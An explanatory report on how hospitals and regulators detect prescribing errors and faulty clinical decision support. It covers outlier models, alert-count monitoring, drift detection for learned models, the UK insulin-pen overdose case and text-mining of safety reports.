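If a diagnosis appears on 2% of prescriptions and a drug on 1%, they would appear together on 0.02% by chance. If they appear together on 0.2%, Q is 10. A Q below 1 means the pair is rarer than expected by chance. The model accepts a drug if it has a Q above 1 with at least one diagnosis or other drug on the same prescription. For a new drug, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the hospital update the software by hand so that it doesn't flag the drug as rare. This solves the problem for drugs the hospital knows it has introduced.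 A new use for an old drug is harder to handle, because no one may think to enter it.

A second reply is to look for a likely explanation of the unusual order. *Automated detection of wrong-drug prescribing errors* (2019) describes an algorithm that combines three clues: whether another drug has a similar name, how often the patient has received the drug, and whether any diagnosis justifies it. In the transplant example, cycloserine is rare and a drug with nearly the same name is standard treatment, which together make a slip much more likely than rarity alone does. The pharmacist also gets a possible explanation to check. But the algorithm looks for a kind of error named in advance, and outlier alerts were attractive partly because they don't require that.

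A hospital can also accept that some alerts will be wrong and keep the total number low. At four alerts a week, as on the Sheba ward, a doctor has time to check each one and continue with the order if it is justified. This works as long as people treat an alert as a reason to check the order, not as proof of an error. Some research already counts alerts as errors. In *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) studied doctors at Sheba and counted a machine-learning system's flags as "presumed" errors. If the flags mark unusual orders, a specialist who takes the most unusual patients could appear to make the most mistakes.

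### Errors among the orders that nobody reviewed

The Pittsburgh and Boston studies asked reviewers to judge only alerts, so they measured PPV but not sensitivity. Hêche and colleagues found the same gap across studies of outlier methods, which often reported that more than 75% of alerts were correct but did not systematically measure sensitivity.

Nguyen and colleagues are an exception, because their seven experts judged prescriptions that the model had accepted as well as ones it had flagged. They reviewed 400 prescriptions, of which the model had flagged 146. In that sample it caught 89.5% of the prescriptions that the experts considered inappropriate. (The paper calls this figure specificity, because it treats an appropriate prescription as the positive result.)

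However, the model flagged only 996 of the 100,000 prescriptions in the full set. Applying the experts' judgments to that set gives a very different result.

| Model's verdict | Prescriptions | Share the experts judged inappropriate | Estimated number inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 996 | 45.5% | 453 |
| Accepted | 99,004 | 3.3% | 3,267 |

By this estimate, the model catches 453 of 3,720 inappropriate prescriptions, or about 12%. The estimate is rough because the 3.3% is based on only about eight prescriptions in the sample. But even if the true share were 1%, the model would catch fewer than a third of the errors.

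The experts agreed with 45.5% of the model's flags when they saw the Q values, but with only 33.9% when they judged the same prescriptions without those values. Reviewers who know that software has flagged an order may be more inclined to find fault with it, which would raise the PPV in any study that shows reviewers only alerts.

Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders*, ran a prospective test at CHU Sainte-Justine, a Canadian hospital. From April to August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders and 1,356 "profiles", or complete drug lists, as typical or atypical. The researchers then compared these ratings with the predictions of an outlier model, using a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity over all possible thresholds. The model did poorly on single orders and satisfactorily on profiles.

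The pharmacists still considered the model a useful screening tool. But they had rated whether orders were unusual, which is easier to judge than whether they were wrong, and the model often failed to match even those ratings on single orders.

There is little recent evidence. Hêche and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025, and the two 2025 studies in their review both trained models on labelled errors. No independent prospective trial of outlier alerts from 2025 or 2026 is known, although one may have appeared after their search.

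A hospital could measure sensitivity by having pharmacists review a random sample of unflagged orders, but this would take a lot of work. If novel errors occur in 50 of every 100,000 orders, as in the earlier example, a pharmacist would have to read about 2,000 orders to come across one, and would still have to recognise it as an error.

### Common care that is wrong

More reviewing would not help an outlier detector catch common mistakes, because common orders are by definition not outliers. Nagata and colleagues found a harmless example with phenobarbital, an epilepsy drug. Doctors at their hospital often prescribe it in doses outside the published range, especially for small children, and check the level in the blood. In the training data, 9.6% of phenobarbital prescriptions exceeded the maximum. The method caught only 70% of the artificial overdoses for this drug, the lowest rate among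 the 21 drugs. Those doctors had good reasons for their doses, but the range the method treats as normal would have widened in the same way if they had been careless.

Frequent pairings can also cause a model to miss errors. In the Taiwanese data, insulin was strongly associated with high blood pressure, which it does not treat. Many patients have both diabetes and high blood pressure, so insulin and a diagnosis of high blood pressure often appear on the same prescription. If a doctor mistakenly ordered insulin for someone with high blood pressure alone, this association could make the order look normal.

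Which orders are common also depends on the place. *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* tested the Taiwanese model on American records and compared its predictions with those of a second version. The two differed most often over opioid painkillers, which the paper attributes to different prescribing habits in Taiwan and the United States. Doctors can't tell from either country's average how many opioids patients should receive.

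Comparing hospitals can expose a bad habit at one of them if the others don't share it. Retraining a model on a single hospital's recent records can make the problem worse. Koppel's team found junior doctors who ordered too little of a drug because of how the screen listed it. If enough doctors did this, the low dose would become the usual one in the records, and a model trained on them might eventually flag the doctor who ordered the right dose.

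## How do hospitals discover that the decision system itself is faulty?

A doctor who gets a warning about a correct dose may complain, but a rule that has stopped working produces no warnings to complain about, so it can stay broken for years.

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disrupts the thyroid gland. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the record system reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder rule, which still depended on code 40.

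At first the fault had no visible effect. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders still appeared. New patients had the new code, but no reminder was due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped treatment and patients with the new one took their place.

Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, found the fault by accident in February 2013 while demonstrating the system to other researchers. He chose this reminder as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 reminders never appeared. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because one patient can trigger the reminder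 many times.

A malfunction like this means that a decision system is not working as its designers intended.

### Sixty-eight malfunctions

Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had heard about malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts performed. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are across the country.

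In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. They interviewed staff at five health care organisations, invited reports online, and searched alert counts and clinicians' comments for unnoticed faults. They classified each case by its cause, how people discovered it, when it began and how it affected the alert.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
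|---|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | An analyst typed the wrong minimum age into a reminder about chlamydia tests |
| The design was wrong | 11 | A rule for all heparins left out the low-molecular-weight forms |
| Nobody added a new code or term to the rule | 10 | A reminder about blood tests for an epilepsy drug ignored a new version of the drug |
| The record software had a defect | 10 | A tool for importing rules scrambled some diagnosis codes |
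| Something went wrong in moving rules between systems | 7 | Staff moved an untested rule into live use along with a finished package |
| The recorded values changed | 6 | The system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Four other causes | 10 | An outside service that sorted drugs into classes stopped working |

Of the 68 rules, 37 had been faulty from the day they went live, and the other 31 had worked at first and failed later. Thirty-three alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, 18 failed to appear when they should have, 14 appeared for the right patients but with the wrong text or advice, and three slowed down the record system.

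User reports led to the discovery of 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Another 17 were found through alert counts, five through clinicians' comments and five through testing. The remaining four were found through changes in the data that a rule used, during a demonstration, or while staff were investigating another fault.

The way the team collected these cases affects the proportions. Interviews and online reports can produce only cases that somebody already knows about, and people notice a wrong alert more easily than a missing one, so silent failures probably make up more than 18 in 68 malfunctions. The researchers also searched the alert counts themselves, so hospitals may ordinarily discover a smaller share of malfunctions from counts than the 17 cases suggest.

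Even when users notice a fault, the people who could fix it may not hear about it. At Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions while software developers and safety leaders mostly did not.

The same kinds of fault recur. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from several organisations, all related to how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug does not reach the bloodstream, so a warning about a tablet might appear for a skin cream. Staff who know these patterns can test for them, but a new type of outside service or software upgrade could cause a fault that fits none of the categories in the 2018 list.

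### Counting alerts

Alert counts can reveal a malfunction even when no one knows its cause. After the amiodarone discovery, Wright's team plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One graph clearly showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept working.

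Finding the cause took much longer. The hospital's written log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and a software fault had corrupted the automatic log, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. They found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition specified a value to match, so no child could meet either one. Somebody later removed both conditions, again without recording the change. The team estimated that the hospital missed about 177,000 reminders in 850 days, or 208 a day.

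Software can compare counts every day and raise an alarm much sooner. The simplest method assumes that alerts occur independently at a steady average rate. The Poisson formula then gives the probability of seeing exactly k alerts in a period:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the number expected in that period, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

If an alert normally fires 40 times a day, the chance that it fires 12 or fewer times on a given day is about one in five million. A hospital with 1,000 such alerts would see a drop this large by chance about once in 13 years, so staff should investigate the same day.

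A rare alert is much harder to monitor. If it fires twice a month on average, the chance of a month with no alerts is:

P(0) = e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

A silent month is therefore weak evidence of a fault. To find how long the silence must last before chance falls below 1%, we solve for the number of months, t:

e^(−2t) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) / 2 ≈ 2.3 months

During those ten weeks, about four or five patients who needed the alert would have gone without it. A 1% limit also produces many false alarms across a whole hospital. If 200 working alerts each fire twice a month on average and staff check them every 2.3 months, about two will have been silent by chance at each check, which adds up to about ten false alarms a year.

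The amiodarone reminder was common, but it failed gradually. During the malfunction, the hospital expected roughly 28 reminders a day and got about 20. Even at the normal rate of 28, about 7% of days would have 20 or fewer reminders, so one day's count would not have been convincing evidence of a fault. Over 30 days, however, the hospital would expect 840 reminders and see 600, about eight standard deviations too low. Counting over longer periods makes small drops visible but delays the detection of large ones, so it makes sense to run both daily and monthly checks.

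The monthly check also needs a fixed baseline. If software compares each month only with the one before, it can miss a slow decline.

Real counts also break the Poisson assumptions. Fewer alerts fire at weekends, so an unadjusted Poisson check might raise an alarm every Saturday. Flu reminders vary with the season. One patient can set off the same alert several times in a visit as different staff open the record, which makes the counts vary more than the formula predicts. Wright and colleagues allowed for some of this by estimating the expected count from the date and whether the day fell on a weekend.

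Counts can also reveal an alert that fires too often, though staff usually notice this without them. After one software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders, including suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Users reported the problem immediately. Alerts fired 1,240,017 times across the hospital, instead of the expected 380,835, before staff fixed it.

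Automated counting helps most when an alert stops firing and nobody reports it. One hospital in the 2018 collection relied on an outside service to check whether orders for scans were appropriate. A connection fault blocked the service's answers for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring detected the fault because the alert had gone from firing over 1,000 times a day to not firing at all.

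### From an odd count to a confirmed fault

More sophisticated models can handle trends and seasonal patterns. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six models. Several, including a Poisson version, were changepoint models, which search for the date when an alert's usual rate shifted. Another, ARIMA, predicts each alert count from earlier ones and looks for large gaps between predicted and actual counts.

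All six anomaly detection methods found the known malfunctions in four decision support systems, according to a summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. This shows that the approach can work. But people had already found those malfunctions, so they may have been easier to detect than those still undiscovered.

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team searched for unknown faults at a 576-bed hospital in Oregon. An expert examined graphs of 226 alerts over about five years (8,300 alert-months, where one alert active for one month counts as one) and picked out 21 whose counts looked odd. The team then studied the rules' editing histories and work logs and questioned the staff responsible for them.

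Four of the 21 were confirmed malfunctions. Eight had changed for legitimate reasons, and the team could not classify the other nine. The four faults were all different:

- An alert about enoxaparin, a form of heparin, depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Pharmacy staff added the real drug to the list, doctors began to choose that instead, and the alert almost stopped.
- Staff switched off a flu vaccine alert after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on.
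- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need for some chemotherapy doses, applied to a clinic department that was no longer active in the record system.
- An edit to an alert about heart disease should have made it fire less often. Instead, the number of alerts at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of these faults, and three of the four had silenced an alert. This supports the suspicion that user reports miss silent failures. At a rate of four malfunctions per 8,300 alert-months, a hospital with 200 alerts would find about one a year. If all nine unresolved cases were also malfunctions, it would find nearly four a year. Neither figure would include rules that had been wrong from the start if their counts never changed.

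Few hospitals have an expert with time to study hundreds of graphs, so the team also tried control charts, a standard method from factory quality control. A chart raises an alarm if one count is more than three standard deviations from the average, or if two of three consecutive counts are more than two standard deviations away on the same side. It also raises an alarm if eight counts in a row fall on the same side of the average, or if six in a row steadily rise or steadily fall.

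For an alert averaging 100 a month, the standard deviation under the Poisson model is the square root of 100, or 10, so a count below 100 − 3 × 10, or 70, raises an alarm. For an alert averaging two a month, the lower limit would be 2 − 3 × 1.4, which is below zero, so even a month with no alerts could not cross it. The chart would signal a problem only after eight silent months, because eight counts in a row would then be below average. The simple calculation above needs only 2.3 months.

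The charts could be used for only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the rest had no stable period to serve as a baseline. They flagged 62 alerts, including 18 of the 19 that looked odd to the expert and 44 that he considered normal. Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, but they measured both against the expert's visual judgments.

Only three of the 62 flagged alerts, about 5%, were confirmed malfunctions. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016) explains that the flu alert was not among them because its seasonal pattern ruled out a control chart. The true share of malfunctions could be higher, since the team did not investigate the 44 alerts that only the charts had flagged. Staff who adopt such charts will probably spend much of their time investigating changes that turn out to be harmless or impossible to explain. Accurate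 change logs would shorten that work.

### What overrides and comments can reveal

Hospitals can also find faults by looking at how clinicians respond to alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians' work at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The team ranked the alerts by how often staff had overridden them between January and June 2023, plotted the trends and showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 experts.

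Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been overridden at a steady rate, while overrides of the other three had risen sharply. Clinicians overrode both groups about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the remaining alerts.

One of the three rising alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no change to the software, but the hospital group had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Interviews also showed that bedside nurses, many of them new, saw these checks as the job of infection control staff. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them. The paper gives no results after this redesign.

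Mayo's definition of a malfunction is broader than Wright's because it covers any undesired output. Under Wright's definition, the isolation alert may not have malfunctioned, because the rule was probably working as designed. The alert had still become a burden, and reviewing the rule alone would not have explained why.

A high override rate is a poor test of whether a rule is broken. The panel said that four of the eight steady alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, and staff overrode those four 86% to 96% of the time. Override rates also can't reveal a silent alert, because staff can't override an alert that never appears.

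Written comments are more specific. Some systems let clinicians type a reason when they override an alert, and an irritated reply may show what is wrong. In one case from the 2018 collection, an alert kept suggesting insulin for patients in the emergency department, and clinicians replied with comments like "Patient already received insulin." An investigation found that the alert's rule missed some earlier doses. Comments led the researchers to five of the 68 malfunctions, although only one site had supplied comments.

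Clinicians' comments on alerts can expose a rule that was wrong from its first day, because the clinician has the patient's record open and can see that the alert is mistaken. Such a rule is difficult to detect from counts, since there is no earlier period when the rule worked to compare against. Many angry comments, though, are about correct alerts that came at a bad time, so a hospital could first look for comments that contradict a fact the rule depends on. If a rule applies to patients who have not had insulin, 20 comments saying that the patient has had it are better evidence of a fault than 200 saying "not now".

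None of this helps with a rule that has never fired for some of the patients it should cover. The vaccination alert for patients without a spleen had this problem because it relied on a summary page that often omitted the operation. To find such a fault, staff must use other data to identify the patients who should have triggered the alert. For the amiodarone reminder, they could search pharmacy and laboratory records for patients who had taken the drug for a year without a thyroid test, then compare that list with the reminders issued. The search must not use the same drug code as the rule, or it will miss the same patients.

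### Monitoring a model before the outcomes arrive

Learned models can fail without any change in the number of alerts. A sepsis model might warn about 50 patients every day while a growing share of the alerts are false. A change in the number is also hard to interpret. When sepsis alerts surged at the start of the pandemic, nobody knew how many were correct.

The most direct check is to compare the system's predictions with what happened to the patients. This takes time, and for some models an expert must review every case to establish the right answer. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, D3M, that tries to detect a decline in performance without those answers.

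D3M uses disagreement between predictions, like one of the scores for unfamiliar patients described earlier. But it judges a whole batch of patients at once, and it aims to raise an alarm only when the model is likely to be getting worse. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single set. Averaging over that range gives the model's ordinary prediction.
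2. The developer takes a batch of familiar patients who were not in the training data. The software draws many alternative sets of predictions from the range and compares each set with the ordinary predictions.
3. It records the highest disagreement in any of these sets, then repeats the process with many other batches. The results show how much disagreement is normal.
4. Once the model is in use, the hospital collects a batch of new patients of the same size. The software finds the highest disagreement in the same way and raises an alarm if it is at or above a chosen limit, such as the level that only 5% of the familiar batches reached.

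For each set of predictions, the calculation is:

disagreement = patients whose prediction differs / patients in the batch

Suppose each batch has 100 patients, and in 95% of the familiar batches the highest disagreement was below 14%. If an alternative set of predictions differs from the ordinary ones for 19 of the 100 new patients, the software raises an alarm.

A winter with more cases of ordinary pneumonia would change the mix of patients but might hardly affect how often the alternative models disagree. If many patients are of a kind that was rare in the model's training data, the alternatives are more likely to disagree and the ordinary prediction is more likely to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about how the patients change.

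A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year for one model. A hospital that ran the same check on 20 models would get about one a week.

The team tested D3M on hospital records from general internal medicine, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. They first trained the model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on patients from each later half-year. Its accuracy hardly changed, so no alarm was needed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. The model's performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change.

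These results are encouraging, but neither test included a decline that occurred naturally. The first had almost no decline to find. In the second, the researchers created the decline by training the model only on younger adults, which a hospital would already know about its own model.

The table shows how often three methods detected a known decline in a heart disease model when the patients came from different hospitals. D3M was less reliable with small batches. Like D3M, Detectron uses disagreement, but it has to train new models and needs the original training data. The classifier test checks whether software can learn to tell new patients from old ones.

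| Patients in the batch | D3M | Detectron | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |

The target false-alarm rate was 10%, so a detection rate of 25% is not much better than raising alarms at random. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that larger batches solved it in their tests. A hospital could collect a few hundred patients with a common condition within weeks, but it might take years for a rare one.

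Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need the training data after the model is installed, which avoids some privacy problems, and it requires little computing. But the developer has to build the model with the special last layer and tune several settings carefully. A hospital that has bought a finished model probably can't add D3M without the vendor's help.

D3M cannot detect some declines, however large the batch. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with a certain infection, but their age, symptoms and test results on admission stay the same. The model would continue to predict the old death rate. D3M uses only the model's inputs, which have not changed, so the disagreement would not change either. The hospital would have to compare the predictions with actual deaths, which it could begin to do after 14 days for this model.

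## How does a new kind of error become a known one?

People usually notice a new kind of error one case at a time. A nurse finds that a patient's blood sugar has dropped for no clear reason, treats it and perhaps files an incident report. Somebody then has to connect that report with similar ones from elsewhere, work out what went wrong and name the error. Until then, hospitals can't write a rule for it or label examples to train a model. Once they do, they still have to check that the new safeguard works.

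### Insulin drawn from a pen

Many people with diabetes inject insulin with a pen. They set the dose on a dial, and the pen works out the volume. Insulin in Britain used to come in one standard strength, 100 units per millilitre, but some pens now hold stronger versions. *High strength, fixed combination and biosimilar insulin products*, a UK government safety notice, lists Humalog and Tresiba pens in strengths of both 100 and 200. The marks on an insulin syringe are correct only for the standard strength. If a nurse draws insulin out of a 200-strength pen and fills the syringe to the 20-unit mark, which is 0.2 mL, the patient gets:

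0.2 mL × 200 units/mL = 40 units

That is twice the intended dose, and an insulin overdose can be fatal. Checking the order would not reveal the mistake, because the doctor ordered 20 units and the nurse picked up the right pen.

Drawing insulin out of a pen with an insulin syringe didn't obviously break any rule. A 2010 national notice required staff to measure insulin with an insulin syringe or a pen (NHS England, 2020), so a nurse who did this was arguably complying. Some staff also had a reason to use a syringe, which seemed to protect them better against needle injuries. Hospitals did not routinely stock safety needles for pens because patients normally use the pens themselves.

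In October 2016 NHS Improvement, then responsible for patient safety in the English health service, searched the national reporting system for insulin names combined with phrases such as "drawing up". It found 56 reports of related incidents since January 2013, 12 of which described insulin being drawn from pens or cartridges. It also asked 22 medication safety officers about the practice, and 12 knew of it happening in their area. On 16 November NHS Improvement issued *Patient Safety Alert Withdrawing insulin from pen devices* (2016), telling organisations to warn staff against the practice, supply safety needles and train staff to use pens.

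Clinicians who read the alert then noticed that the official product information for some insulins explicitly allowed people to draw the drug out with a syringe. They told the UK medicines regulator, and in May 2017 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a "signal", meaning a possible risk that needs investigation. EMA already had guidance on this error for strong insulins, but the product information for some ordinary-strength ones still permitted it. In November 2017 EMA ordered companies to delete a passage that let users draw insulin from a cartridge if the pen or pump failed.

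The error got a formal category in January 2018, when NHS England's *Never Events list 2018* (2018) included insulin overdoses due to abbreviations or the wrong device. A Never Event is a serious incident that existing safeguards should always prevent. According to the NHS's *Revised SPC Levemir insulin detemir products*, drawing insulin from a pen and injecting it with a syringe is one of the three situations that count.

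The evidence that the safeguards worked is weak. NHS Improvement's *Provisional publication of Never Events* lists one case between April and December 2019. The 12 earlier reports came from a 42-month period, or about 2.6 every nine months. Even if nothing had improved, there would be a 27% chance of one case or none. The two counts also come from different reporting systems, and NHS England (2021) warns against comparing Never Events from before and after February 2018, when the definitions changed.

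### Comparing one product with all the others

Drug regulators also use a statistical method, disproportionality analysis, to find problems in large collections of reports. It asks whether a problem makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on other products. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 200 reports on one drug mention a problem, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports on all other drugs:

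reporting odds ratio = (20 / 180) / (200 / 19,800) = 11

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval here runs from 6.8 to 17.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a single report out of ten also gives a ratio of 11, with an interval above 1, so analysts usually want at least three reports before they take a ratio seriously.

A ratio of 11 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug causes the problem, or even that the problem is more common with it, because the calculation counts reports rather than patients. If a news story made people three times as likely to report this problem with this drug, 60 of the drug's reports would mention the problem and 180 would not. The ratio would rise to 33 even if no more patients were affected. Doctors may also prescribe the drug to sicker patients, who would have had the problem anyway.

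The method would have worked poorly for the insulin pens. A nurse can draw insulin from any company's pen with a syringe, so comparing one pen with the others might give a ratio near 1 however common the practice was. Comparing pens with tablets would give a very high ratio, but only because tablets aren't drawn into syringes.

Analysts must also be able to count the reports that mention the problem. Drug safety reports carry codes from a standard dictionary called MedDRA, which had no specific code for drawing insulin from a pen. Staff had to file such reports under broad terms like "wrong technique in product usage process", alongside many unrelated mistakes. EMA's minutes list the pen problem among signals from sources other than the European reporting systems.

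### Searching the text of the reports

If a problem has no code, someone has to look for it in the written descriptions. *Implementation and comparison of two text mining methods* (Eskildsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways to do this for the insulin error. Several of the team worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin pens and supplied 154,209 reports from its database.

After EMA opened the signal, company staff had found 117 cases by searching under two MedDRA codes. Reading those cases showed the team how people describe the error and which other codes might hide it. They used this knowledge to build the searches:

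- The standard search looked for reports that contained the word "syringe" and had at least one of 12 codes.
- I2E, a commercial text-mining program, looked for patterns of words that describe the error.
- CPR, a program from the University of Copenhagen, marked descriptive words in each report and removed reports whose text showed that the person had not made the error. It kept the rest only if a descriptive word appeared within eight words of "syringe" in the same sentence.

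For the test, a researcher read 2,533 reports, a random tenth of those filed under device problems or medication errors. Forty-two described the error.

| Search | Reports retrieved | Test cases found | Published PPV | Rough corrected PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,104 | 37 of 42 | 3.4% | 34% |
| CPR | 2,042 | 38 of 42 | 1.9% | 19% |
| I2E | 2,019 | 33 of 42 | 1.6% | 16% |

The published PPVs look far too low. Each is the number of cases found in the one-tenth sample divided by the number of reports that the search retrieved from the full database. If the sample was typical, each search found about ten times as many real cases, which gives the figures in the last column. The two text-mining programs may have done slightly better, because they could also find cases outside the group from which the team drew the sample.

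CPR found one more test case than the standard search but gave staff nearly twice as many reports to read. The results therefore don't support replacing the standard search with text mining, and Eskildsen and colleagues recommend using the two together.

All three searches depended on the 117 known cases, so they tested how well software finds more examples of an error that people have already described. This is still valuable, because the sample suggests that the database held about 420 cases, far more than the original 117, although the first search covered fewer products and a shorter period. All three searches missed two reports because they didn't contain the word "syringe", and the standard search missed another three because their codes were not among the 12.

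### Language models sort reports into old boxes

Most recent work with language models sorts reports into categories that people chose beforehand. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, a Swedish study from 2026, used 75,000 incident reports from one region to develop instructions for OpenAI's o4-mini. In a test on 200 reports, the model agreed with pharmacists 96% of the time on whether a report was about medication and chose the right subcategory 76.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the disagreements in the first task came mainly from ambiguous language and missing context, and reports of an unfamiliar error are likely to have both.

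Other projects have similarly fixed goals. *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text* (Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2025) used a model to read Italian reports of patient falls and record where each fall happened and what injury it caused. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how well models triage safety events, draws on Japan's national incident reports and on Minnesota's list of 29 events that hospitals must report. A model that sorts reports by such a list cannot classify a thirtieth kind of event unless someone gives it an option for events outside the list.

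Sorting reports by severity can also hide a new error. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes a tool, trained on 7,094 reports from one institution and 571 from an international system, that picks out the most serious radiotherapy reports. Such a tool saves reviewers time, but the pen reports would probably have been at the bottom of its list. NHS Improvement noted that they described little or no harm, and it issued the alert because of the harm that could have happened.

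Software can help find new classes of error by grouping similar reports without a predefined list of classes. It turns each report into a set of numbers that reflects its wording and puts reports with similar numbers together. A person then reads each group and decides what the reports have in common. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review, mentions an earlier project that used a related statistical method to look for hidden risks in radiotherapy reports.

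Rare errors are hard to find this way. Diabetes on the Net gives a total of 33,605 insulin errors reported to the national system from 2013 to 2015. The 12 pen reports came from a slightly longer period, so they made up roughly one in 3,000 insulin reports. If software divided all the insulin reports into 100 equal groups, each would contain about 336. Even if all 12 pen reports landed in one group, they would be less than 4% of it, and a reader might well label the group "needle problems". With 2,000 groups, the pen reports could make up most of one, but someone would have to read all 2,000 groups.

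A language model could do much of that reading and suggest a name for each group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this on a national collection of reports.

Models may be more useful in the investigation that follows. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four language models to find the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents. The radiation oncology review reports that this work achieved over 90% accuracy against expert analysis. But these were published cases, already selected and clearly written up, and the first reports of a new error are rarely as clear.

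### Unusual prescribing across England

Prescribing data can reveal a problem even if nobody reports it. England publishes monthly totals of the drugs that each general practice prescribes, and the website OpenPrescribing uses them to compare practices. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* (Walker, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) added a method that detects when a practice's prescribing is drifting away from that of the others.

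On each measure, a practice has a percentile from 0 to 100, and a higher one usually means worse prescribing. The method takes the average percentile over 12 months and then keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum:

new total = old total + this month's percentile − (average + K)

K is half a standard deviation, which allows for small random changes. The method resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alert when it reaches five standard deviations. A second total works the same way in the other direction.

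Suppose a practice averages the 40th percentile with a standard deviation of 4. K is then 2, and the alert threshold is 20. If the practice moves to the 48th percentile and stays there, the total grows by 6 a month and triggers an alert in the fourth month, when it reaches 24. A simple limit of three standard deviations above the average would be 52, which the practice would never cross.

One measure was the share of prescriptions for the contraceptive desogestrel that specified an expensive brand after a cheap generic version had become available. One local group of practices had averaged about the 9th percentile but had climbed to the 27th by the time of an alert in August 2013. At first its own prescribing hardly changed while other areas switched to the generic. A hospital that compares its records only with its own past would miss this kind of error, in which a habit becomes wrong because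 practice elsewhere has improved.

The method looks for new changes in 32 measures that clinicians and pharmacists defined beforehand. It produced about 2.7 alerts per practice per month, or roughly 20,000 across England. Walker and colleagues considered this number appropriate but did not formally test whether the alerts were useful.

Hopcroft, Massey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Identification of Unusual Prescribing Behavior*, went further and screened 2,369 drugs and other prescribed substances in 6,476 practices without choosing any measures in advance. This makes the screening hypothesis-free. For each substance, they calculated its share of all prescriptions in the same class, then compared each practice with the rest:

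z-score = (practice's share − average share) / standard deviation

They did the same for larger NHS organisations. In Devon, levofloxacin made up 29% of prescriptions for its class of antibiotics, compared with an average of 5% elsewhere, which gave a z-score of 6.6. That difference seems worth following up. But gripe mixture, a remedy for babies with wind, had a higher z-score, 8.3, based on a single prescription.

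Each organisation sees its ten highest and ten lowest results, so even a practice that prescribes perfectly gets 20 results to review. Devon's medicines team discussed possible reasons for its results and gathered more data when it couldn't find a good clinical explanation. Hopcroft and colleagues report that the screening sometimes finds prescribing that deserves investigation and sometimes issues people already know about.

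Like other comparisons between sites, this screening can't expose a bad habit shared by the whole country. It also ignores doses, so a practice that always prescribed twice the right dose of a common drug would look ordinary. The data are totals without patient details, so someone still has to read the patient records to find out whether anything went wrong.

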